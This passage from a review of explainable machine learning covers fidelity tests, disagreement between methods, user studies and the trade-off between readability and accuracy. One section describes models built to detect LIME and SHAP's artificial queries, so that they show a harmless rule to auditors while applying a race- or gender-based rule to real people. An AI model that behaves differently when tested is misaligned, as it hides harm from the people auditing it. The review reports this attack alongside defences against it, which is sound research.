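| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

When nothing was fitted, SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. Partial dependence won on all five artificial designs with independent features, but by only 0.005 on average. This fits the theory, since averaged Shapley values estimate the same curves as partial dependence when features are independent, with some added noise.

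Rescaling removes most of SHAP's lead over partial dependence, which suggests that the partial dependence curves had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that off-distribution predictions stretch or shrink the curves, though they did not test this directly. In artificial data with correlations of 0.85, rescaling raised the R² of partial dependence by 59% for neural networks but only 4% for random forests, whose predictions stay within the range of their leaf values. When features were independent, rescaling gave almost no gain, so a large gain can be a sign that features are dependent. Selbæk and Hammer left out one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly there for one model that the result dominated every average.

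Rescaling helped LIME the most because a penalty in its regression shrinks the slopes, but LIME still did worse than a control that used no explanation. For the control, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's predictions in each bin and rescaled the resulting curves, which gave an R² of 0.781.

As with other measures of fidelity, an unfaithful explanation can score well on this test, such as one that attributes the predictions for the lender's records entirely to the job. Describing interactions also doesn't improve an explanation's score.

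### Testing the measures on damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer then tested the measures themselves. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves, or by shuffling each curve's values so that the effects no longer matched the right feature values. They recorded how often each measure gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

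| Measure | What it measures | Mild noise | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether the output changes most when features with large contributions are replaced | 94% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | R² against the model's predictions | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Whether contributions predict the effect of small random changes | 76% | 35% |
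| Sparseness | How unequal the contributions are | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | How few features receive most of the credit | 34% | 28% |

Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the metric's dependence on the size of the contributions, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity favoured damaged explanations at every level of noise, because noise tends to inflate a few features and so concentrate the credit on them. Neither was designed to measure faithfulness, but people may read them that way when a benchmark lists them beside measures of faithfulness.

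The new test did not beat faithfulness correlation, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Even a good result here has limits. An explanation that never changed would get a perfect max-sensitivity score but be useless. Faithfulness correlation reliably identified damaged explanations for tabular data, but Nishankar and colleagues found that it barely separated different methods for explaining image networks.

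### Models that behave differently when tested

The checks so far assume that the model treats test inputs and real inputs alike. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that violate this assumption. They started with classifiers that used only race or, for loans, gender. They then added a detector for artificial records, so that the model applied the biased rule to records that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. LIME and SHAP learn mainly from artificial records, so their explanations described the harmless rule.

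They tested this on COMPAS records, crime data for American communities and German credit records. The models designed to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions about real cases as the biased classifiers. Yet LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the German applicants. For one defendant, race had a weight of −0.42 in LIME's explanation before the attack and zero afterwards.

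SHAP was harder to fool. It no longer ranked the sensitive feature first for 84% of COMPAS cases, 100% of the communities and 85% of German applicants. But these models matched the biased decisions in only 91%, 75% and 80% of real cases, so hiding the bias from SHAP meant reducing it. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, race dropped from first place less often, in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues explain that Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

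*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a defence that checks for answers that are unusual for the given input. This can expose a model that treats test records differently from real ones, and a further step repairs the explanation. The defence works better for SHAP than for LIME because SHAP's artificial records are more realistic. The auditor needs realistic records, which may be expensive to obtain, and has to limit the rate of queries to avoid alerting the company being audited.

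Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, which is a reason to use both. *SHLIME* (2025) tests combinations of the two as a defence, and some of them detect the bias substantially better. An auditor can also avoid artificial records by studying past decisions about real people, as Tan and colleagues did with COMPAS. A model can't evade this kind of audit by detecting artificial records, but the auditor can only study combinations of features that occur in the real ones.

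### When an attribution is no better than a guess

An explanation can mislead without any dishonesty by the developer. Suppose a score depends only on income. An applicant earns $30,000, and the lender compares her with five people who earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. With a single feature, the Shapley value is her score minus the average score of the group. Here are four possible models:

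| Model | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | Average | Her Shapley value | Effect of a $10,000 raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| R | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| S | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | +1 | −1 |

A modest raise could help or hurt her whether her Shapley value for income is 0 or +1. That value depends on the model's scores at incomes far from her own, which don't affect what a modest raise would do.

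Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, the Shapley axiom also called efficiency: the contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the comparison group's average.
- Linearity: if the model is a plain sum of one function per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

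SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's responses along a path from a reference input. The theorem also requires the comparison group to include values outside the range in question, and the model to be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible.

Now take any two ways the model might behave near the case, such as rising and falling with income. Under these conditions, there are models of both kinds with the same attribution. For any rule that uses the attribution to decide between them,

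guaranteed success rate on rising models + guaranteed success rate on falling models ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves a total of 1. The result also applies to judging whether a feature matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for concluding from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival results.

This is a worst-case theorem, so it does not show that attributions fail for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did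 much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values, like anchors, give no useful information about how an arbitrarily deep tree classifies other cases. Any finite number of such explanations has the same problem. The researchers suggest supplying information about the model, such as the depth of the tree, along with the explanation.

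The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and query the model for the answer. To find out whether a raise would help the applicant, the lender can run the model with her income at $40,000. For whether a feature matters within a given range, they give a test that samples values at random and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a set amount. It never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect of one feature is

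1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, and n is the number of queries. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The user also needs to know L, which is rarely available for an opaque model.

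### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several methods and find that the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how much LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods disagree in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They used enough samples that chance should explain little of the disagreement. When they compared each method's 11 top-ranked words for a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of these words in the same position. For a network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants.

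Agreement was better when LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches of photographs, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings. The correlation was only 0.001 between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, two gradient methods that ranked single pixels.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they can measure different things. Suppose a score rises by 1 point for every $10,000 of income, and an applicant earns $20,000 when the average is $30,000. A gradient method gives income a value of +1, because more income would raise her score. SHAP gives it −1, because her income is below the average. Krishna and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. The two methods that report slopes agreed strongly with each other, as did the two that multiply slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a reference point, but agreement between the two groups was poor.

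If two methods are meant to answer the same question, with the same features and replacement values, and they disagree, at least one is wrong. The cause may be too few samples, a poor linear fit or a fault in the software. Selbæk and Hammer found that when LIME's standard software explains a predicted number, reading the slopes from the most obvious place in its output reverses every sign. They now check for this by running LIME on a model whose prediction is known to rise with one feature and confirming that the slope is positive.

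An analyst can also cause a conflict by changing how a feature is represented, for instance by replacing exact ages with age bands. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested such changes and found that LIME's attributions changed while the R² of its local fit stayed almost constant. A good local fit is therefore no evidence that the explanation would stay the same if the data were recorded differently.

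*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between methods explaining one model from disagreement between explanations of different models that make the same predictions. In the second case, the models may use different features, and a good method should report the difference. For example, two loan models may rely on different copies of the job column.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checks explanations without needing a known answer. It compares explanations across models of nearly equal accuracy and tests whether differences in the explanations match differences in how the models respond to altered inputs. Neither LIME nor SHAP got the direction of these differences entirely right. On wine-quality data, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models on almost every input, while SHAP's top feature varied. The models may all have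 depended mainly on that feature, or LIME's straight-line fits may have missed real differences between them.

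## Do readable models and explanations help people?

Automatic checks compare an explanation with a model but don't test how people use the explanation. User studies measure several things, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a loan officer who knows the formula 2A + B + 3AB can calculate any applicant's score, but she can't tell from the formula that the lender has recorded an applicant's job wrongly.

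| Outcome | What participants do | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the model's output | The gap between guess and output, or the share of correct guesses |
| Noticing mistakes | Judge cases that the model gets badly wrong | How far people move away from the model's answer |
| Decisions | Make their own judgement with the model's help | Accuracy, compared with people who have no explanation |
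| Trust | Rate their confidence, or revise a first guess after seeing the model's | Questionnaire scores, or how far people move towards the model |

Explanations that increase people's trust in a model help only if the model is trustworthy. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, legal experts trusted a biased bail classifier far more after reading rules that hid the bias.

### Pricing flats with a visible model

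*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

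In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no model. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary flats, people with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model alone, so they would have done better to follow its predictions more closely.

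To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to that price than people who could not. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, their estimates were also further from the actual selling price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

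In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat by themselves before they saw the model. The researchers could then measure trust by behaviour:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the model's coefficients did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each flat.

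The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights did worse again if they got no warning. The warning improved everyone's estimates, and the weights then made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the flat itself. That would also fit an unplanned comparison, in which people who saw all eight weights did worst at simulating the model and at pricing ordinary flats.

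### Predicting a model's next answer

A neural network can't be summarized in two easily remembered weights. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 students who had taken courses in computing or statistics. One network classified film reviews, and another predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students predicted the networks' answers for new inputs and for altered versions of inputs whose answers they had seen. They did each test first without explanations and then with them. The networks' answers were right half the time, so a student who always gave the true answer would match them only half the time.

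Before seeing explanations, students answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
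| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on income and prototypes on altered inputs, are statistically significant. Both have margins of error of about 9 points, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons. The other methods may still have small benefits. The prototype model was itself a readable network, nearly as accurate as the networks that the other methods explained, but it had no consistent advantage over those methods.

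In one of the failures, a network rated a review as positive, and the anchor for that rating was the single word "bittersweet". In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and the rating became negative. The anchor was no help with the altered review because it applied only when "bittersweet" was present.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were associated with better predictions, so asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing how well they predict with it.

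The best form of explanation also depends on the model. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gave 340 people a short decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of the two. These were surrogates for neural networks that classified mushrooms and wines, and they matched the networks' predictions on 90% of the cases people saw. The researchers hid the real labels so that knowing about wine would not help.

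With the explanation on screen, people correctly predicted the mushroom network's output 78.7% of the time using the tree and 65.6% using the weights. The mushroom data were less linear than the wine data, which suits a tree. On the wine data, when the explanation was no longer on screen, people who had studied the weights were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who had studied the tree. People seem to remember weights more easily than thresholds. Making the trees or lists longer had no significant effect.

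People found it harder to change the network's answer by changing one feature. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. These figures may overstate how much the explanations help, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who had failed a comprehension check.

### Fraud analysts and doctors

Students and online volunteers may not behave like people who make such decisions for a living. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Each reviewer saw a model's risk score, sometimes with one of eight kinds of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was a risk. The eight kinds differed mainly in what they substituted for an absent feature.

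None of them reliably improved accuracy. The estimated effects on the odds of a correct decision ranged from a 24% fall to a 19% rise, and the margins of error were wide enough that moderate help or harm is still possible. Reviewers were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth.

Three kinds of Shapley value did raise the odds of a higher confidence rating, by 49% to 58%. One replaced absent features with averages, another with values from similar cases, and the third with values from counterfactuals. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a danger of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They also found that automatic measures such as deletion tests did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

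That study did not compare readable models with after-the-fact explanations. The closest comparison involving clinicians is a pilot study, *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), which asked 14 health professionals about a model of maternal health risk in Bangladesh. The model combined an opaque ensemble of trees with readable rules, such as one that predicts high risk from high blood pressure and high blood sugar. According to *FairHealth* (2026), which describes the same pilot, 71.4% preferred the rules together with SHAP, 24% preferred SHAP alone and 5% preferred the score without an explanation. Nobody could choose the rules alone, so the clinicians may have liked the rules or simply wanted more information. The comparison covered only preferences, so it does not show that anyone made better decisions.

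Presentation can also affect what doctors think of an explanation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribed blood products before operations. The doctors rated formats designed for clinicians higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), none of the seven radiologists agreed that the heat maps were specific enough.

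The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports more favourable results. Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic decisions. Four studies found no significant change, including one in which emergency physicians kept their original diagnoses.

Counts like these give a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. In one of the positive studies, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors had both an AI system's answers and its explanations, so the answers may account for most of the gain.

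### Do people and models do better together?

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard. If a model is right 90% of the time and its advice raises a doctor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the doctor has improved but is still less accurate than the model alone.

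In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies to see whether feedback mattered. Feedback meant telling people the right answer after each case, which lets them learn when to believe the model. The results are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the person and model together did better than the better of the two alone.

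| Studies with explanations | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The result for feedback is promising, but it is uncertain because its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomize feedback. Even if feedback works, a loan officer would rarely get it in time for it to help.

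Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations helped people spot deceptive text but not judge whether a text was favourable. Most readers can already do the latter, so the explanations added little.

### Are developers the right readers?

Supporters of readable models could reply that these experiments mostly recruit the wrong people, because the benefit comes earlier, when developers and domain experts find and fix faults before anyone else uses the model. The best-known example is the pneumonia study, in which a plot exposed the asthma problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give another example from their own work. The visible weights seem to have distracted their participants, but the researchers used those weights to design a flat that the model would overprice. They note that this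 would have been harder with a black box.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well data scientists find such faults. They planted problems in census data and trained two models of nearly equal accuracy to predict high incomes. One was a GAM, and the other was an opaque ensemble of trees with SHAP explanations. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each explored one of the models and answered questions about six common problems.

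The 11 participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38, but only four participants questioned it. One GAM user wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names.

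A survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools. GAM users read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort. About half of the participants saw charts in which the names of the most and least important features had been deliberately swapped. In this group, GAM users were rightly less confident than SHAP users that the model was reasonable. This is direct evidence that a readable model can be easier for developers to understand than an opaque one with explanations, although it comes largely from Microsoft Research, which developed the GAM software.

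The advantage did not extend to the final decision. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data or the model, and about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use. GAM and SHAP users did not differ significantly on either measure. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant on charts explaining single predictions. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, which somewhat supports the idea that expert readers benefit more.

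Some practitioners may not test their own understanding. *Position* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only readable models. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, some of the nine answered that the model was inherently interpretable. That is a good reason to think the explanation matches the model, but people can still misread a correct explanation, as Kaur and colleagues' participants often did with a chart of a readable model.

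Knowledge of the subject may matter as much as skill with models. Doctors had firm expectations about asthma, but most of the 11 data scientists knew little about the census data, so they had less reason to expect any particular result at age 38.

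## When should a readable model replace an opaque one?

People often misread readable models, but if such models were always as accurate as opaque ones, there would still be little reason to use anything else. Rudin's 2018 paper on high-stakes decisions argued that for many important problems they are. Her argument has three steps:

1. No explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful to it.
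2. For many high-stakes problems, some readable model predicts just as well.
3. Lenders, courts and hospitals should therefore use the readable model.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues for the first step on the grounds that an explanation covering everything the model computes would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. An explanation short enough to read must leave something out or get something wrong. If a surrogate model gives the wrong reason for an applicant's refusal, the applicant has no way of knowing.

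Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, describe two ways a lender's explanation for refusing a loan can go wrong. The lender may tell the applicant that factors A and B led to the refusal when other factors did. Or it may say truthfully that A and B were important without saying how it used them or whether anything else mattered.

This step works best against surrogates and attributions, because they stand in for the whole calculation. The single trees that Vidal and colleagues compiled from random forests match the forests exactly, but one had 2,279 leaves. Narrower statements about an opaque model can be short and true. If the lender reruns the loan score with lower debt for an applicant who has a job and high debt, it can truthfully tell her that reducing her debt would raise her score from 2 to 6.

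An analyst who queries a model can get correct answers to particular questions without knowing whether those were the right questions to ask. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s rejected neural networks because the networks could have problems that the researchers had not thought to look for.

### The case for keeping the opaque model

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations should suit their readers, which is easier if the explanation is separate from the model. A statistician may be comfortable with a network of conditional probabilities, but most people would find a weighted sum easier to understand. Some users only want the evidence for a prediction, while an engineer looking for a fault may want the evidence against it. A rule list offers only rules, and its designer has to decide in advance how many to allow.

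Readable models can offer most of these advantages too. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual searches work on any model an analyst can query, including a point score. A lender could give each audience a different explanation of its point score and check every explanation against the score.

Opaque models have commercial advantages too. Rudin and colleagues note that companies don't want to reveal models that competitors could use, and they concede that readable models are harder to design. But the main disagreement is about accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a readable model may be preferable if it uses a few carefully designed features and predicts as well as a black box. They think such a model is often impossible to build, while Rudin thinks it is normal for tabular data.

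### Why noisy outcomes leave room for simple models

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. In the same paper he described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect makes the dilemma disappear, because if a dataset has many good models, some are likely to be simple.

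Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a given class for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here L is the average loss on the training data, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is how much worse than f* a model in the set may be. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in the set.

The loan example shows how noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes, can enlarge this set. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and repay with these probabilities:

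| Steady job | Low debt | Chance of repaying | Better decision | Accuracy lost by deciding the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20% | Refuse | 15 points |
| Yes | No | 48% | Refuse | 1 point |
| No | Yes | 48% | Refuse | 1 point |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | Approve | 20 points |

A lender that knows only whether an applicant has a job and whether they have low debt sees four kinds of applicant. It can approve or refuse each kind, so it has 16 possible rules. The best rule approves only applicants with both features and is right 68.5% of the time. If θ is 2 percentage points, the Rashomon set contains the four rules whose accuracy is within 2 points of the best. These rules require both features, a job, low debt, or at least one of the two. The Rashomon ratio is 4/16, or 25%, and two of the four rules need only one feature.

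If applicants with both features always repay and everyone else always defaults, the best rule is always right. Each wrong decision lowers accuracy by 25 points, so no other rule comes within 2 points of the best.

With real data, the analyst does not know these probabilities and has to learn from a sample. Rudin and colleagues describe how noise then leads to simpler models:

1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error depend more on which cases happen to be in the sample.
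2. Good results on the training data become a poorer guide to new cases, because a complex model can fit accidents of the sample.
3. The analyst notices this when testing the model and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best.

A geometric argument suggests that even simpler models can be accurate enough. Let the distance between two models be how much their predictions differ, and suppose every model in the analyst's class has a simpler one within a distance δ. If ten balls of radius δ, each centered on a model in the class, fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, then each ball contains a different simpler model. The set therefore contains at least ten simpler models, all nearly as accurate as the best.

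The argument therefore depends on there being enough noise to produce many good models, and a simple class of models that can closely approximate the complex one. Proving that a particular dataset has a simple, accurate model is generally hard, but Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms as a quick check. If very different algorithms perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

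An analyst with millions of records also has less reason to simplify, because chance patterns in the sample average out as the data grows, even if each outcome is just as random. Someone must also choose θ. A loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy means 2,000 more wrong decisions for every 100,000 applicants.

Noise also helps explain why a readable model can be a poor surrogate for an opaque model but a good replacement for it. The opaque model's outputs have no randomness, so a surrogate has to reproduce a complicated function in full. A replacement trained on repayments only has to predict them as well as their randomness allows. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect simpler surrogates to imitate an opaque model less faithfully, even where a simpler model could predict the real outcomes just as accurately.

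### Images and language

Rudin makes an exception for computer vision and language, where she considers the outcomes free of noise. For example, whether a given photograph contains a chair does not change. She says complex neural networks dominate such tasks but have made little difference to the many problems with noisy outcomes.

Complex models do not always outperform simple ones on low-noise data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, almost any method does well, which Rudin and colleagues attribute to the wide gaps between the classes. Language does not clearly count as low-noise, because the next word is often hard to predict, yet large language models predict text much better than small ones do. The argument seems to fail here on its other condition, since no known small model closely approximates a large language model.

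Rudin and colleagues conclude that readable models should be the default for high-stakes decisions when outcomes are noisy and readable models have worked well on similar problems. They allow exceptions if the opaque model is 100% accurate, if nobody needs a reason (as when software outlines structures in a medical scan), or if there is no practical way to build a readable model. The accuracy exception would rarely apply, because even in their example, detecting lesions in medical images, real detectors make mistakes.

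### How much accuracy does readability cost?

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset for a competition to explain black boxes. The task was to predict loan defaults from 23 features of people's credit histories. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers did not think an accurate readable model existed. Seven kinds of model were right between 69.7% and 73.8% of the time, give or take about 2 points. A readable model scored highest. It combines several small scores, each for one aspect of credit history. A decision tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, was right about 72% of the time, about the same as boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network.

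Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, had reported something similar in a published comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. His models did equally well on test data with any number of features from 27 to 36, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

Broader comparisons partly support her. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested six methods on 24 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Two of them, LightGBM and XGBoost, were opaque ensembles of boosted trees. The others were the explainable boosting machine (EBM), RuleFit and two versions of IAIML, Krishnamoorthy's method, which combines short patterns.

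| Model | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 rules and terms |
| IAIML, relaxed version | 0.9002 | 140 patterns and features |
| IAIML, version with pair terms | 0.8980 | 134 patterns and features |

Out of 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, LightGBM would rank only 14 more correctly than the EBM, but 91 more than RuleFit. On these data, replacing an opaque model with an EBM loses almost no ranking accuracy, while replacing it with a much smaller model loses a modest amount. The EBM's 2,278 cells are easier to read than that number suggests, because people see them as curves and heat maps, but an EBM is still much more complex than a seven-leaf tree that fits on a card.

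Smaller models did better on some small datasets. On three medical datasets with 155 to 768 patients, the better of the two IAIML versions beat every other method by 0.5 to 1.0 AUC points. Picking the better version after seeing the results favours IAIML a little, but small models are also less able to fit noise in a small sample.

### What a gap on a leaderboard means

The performance gap looks larger on TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. For the first edition, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that they judged to represent real prediction tasks. They tuned each method thoroughly and combined the predictions of its differently tuned versions. After this tuning and combining, the EBM had an Elo rating of 1292, compared with 1569 for the leader, a neural network called RealMLP.

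Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict how often one competitor will beat another:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The 277-point gap means RealMLP should beat the EBM about 83% of the time. But a method that is slightly better every time gets the same rating as one that is far better every time, so the rating does not show how much accuracy a user would lose.

TabArena also reports a measure called improvability, which does use the size of the errors. For each dataset it is

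(method's error − best method's error) / method's error

averaged over all the datasets. It was 14.4% for the EBM and 6.4% for RealMLP. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Suppose the EBM has an AUC of 0.900 on a dataset where both methods have their average improvability. The best method's AUC would then be about 0.914 and RealMLP's about 0.909. An 83% win rate can therefore go with a difference of about 0.009 in AUC, close to the difference between LightGBM and RuleFit in the table above.

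The EBM did not match LightGBM on TabArena. LightGBM's improvability was 8.3%, while the tuned EBM's was 15.0% without combining multiple tuned versions. Combining versions may help some methods more than others, and it makes EBMs harder to read. TabArena also includes tasks where the outcome is a number or one of several categories.

Opaque models have since improved. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a September report from Prior Labs, which develops the tabular foundation model TabPFN, ranks a version of that model first on TabArena. The report's leaderboard does not show the EBM, and Elo ratings from the two editions are not comparable because they depend on which models compete. But RealMLP, the leader in 2025, now has an improvability of 14.3%, mainly because its competition is stronger. Unless EBMs have improved just as quickly, they are probably further behind the best opaque models than they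 were in 2025.

Improvability can also exaggerate small differences. Prior Labs found that most of the gap between TabPFN-3.5 and a competitor that scored better on this measure came from two datasets where both models had AUCs above 0.997. If one model has an AUC of 0.9970 and another 0.9985, the second has half the error, but it ranks only 15 more pairs correctly out of 10,000.

TabArena also splits its data at random, whereas a lender trains on past borrowers and predicts for later ones. The BeyondArena benchmark includes tests on later periods and on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still lead BeyondArena on time-based, grouped and very large datasets, though TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on time-based and grouped data with up to 100,000 rows. The best model on a leaderboard may therefore not be the best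 for a particular lender.

### Choosing among readable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* did not include opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable one, but it can help with choosing among readable models. Symbolic regression was nearly as good as EBMs at predicting a number. It did especially well on small datasets and also worked well with many features. It did relatively worse on large datasets, probably because it favors short formulas, which limited its use of the extra detail. Linear models did poorly when the relationships were curved, but when one feature closely tracked the outcome, most methods did about equally well.

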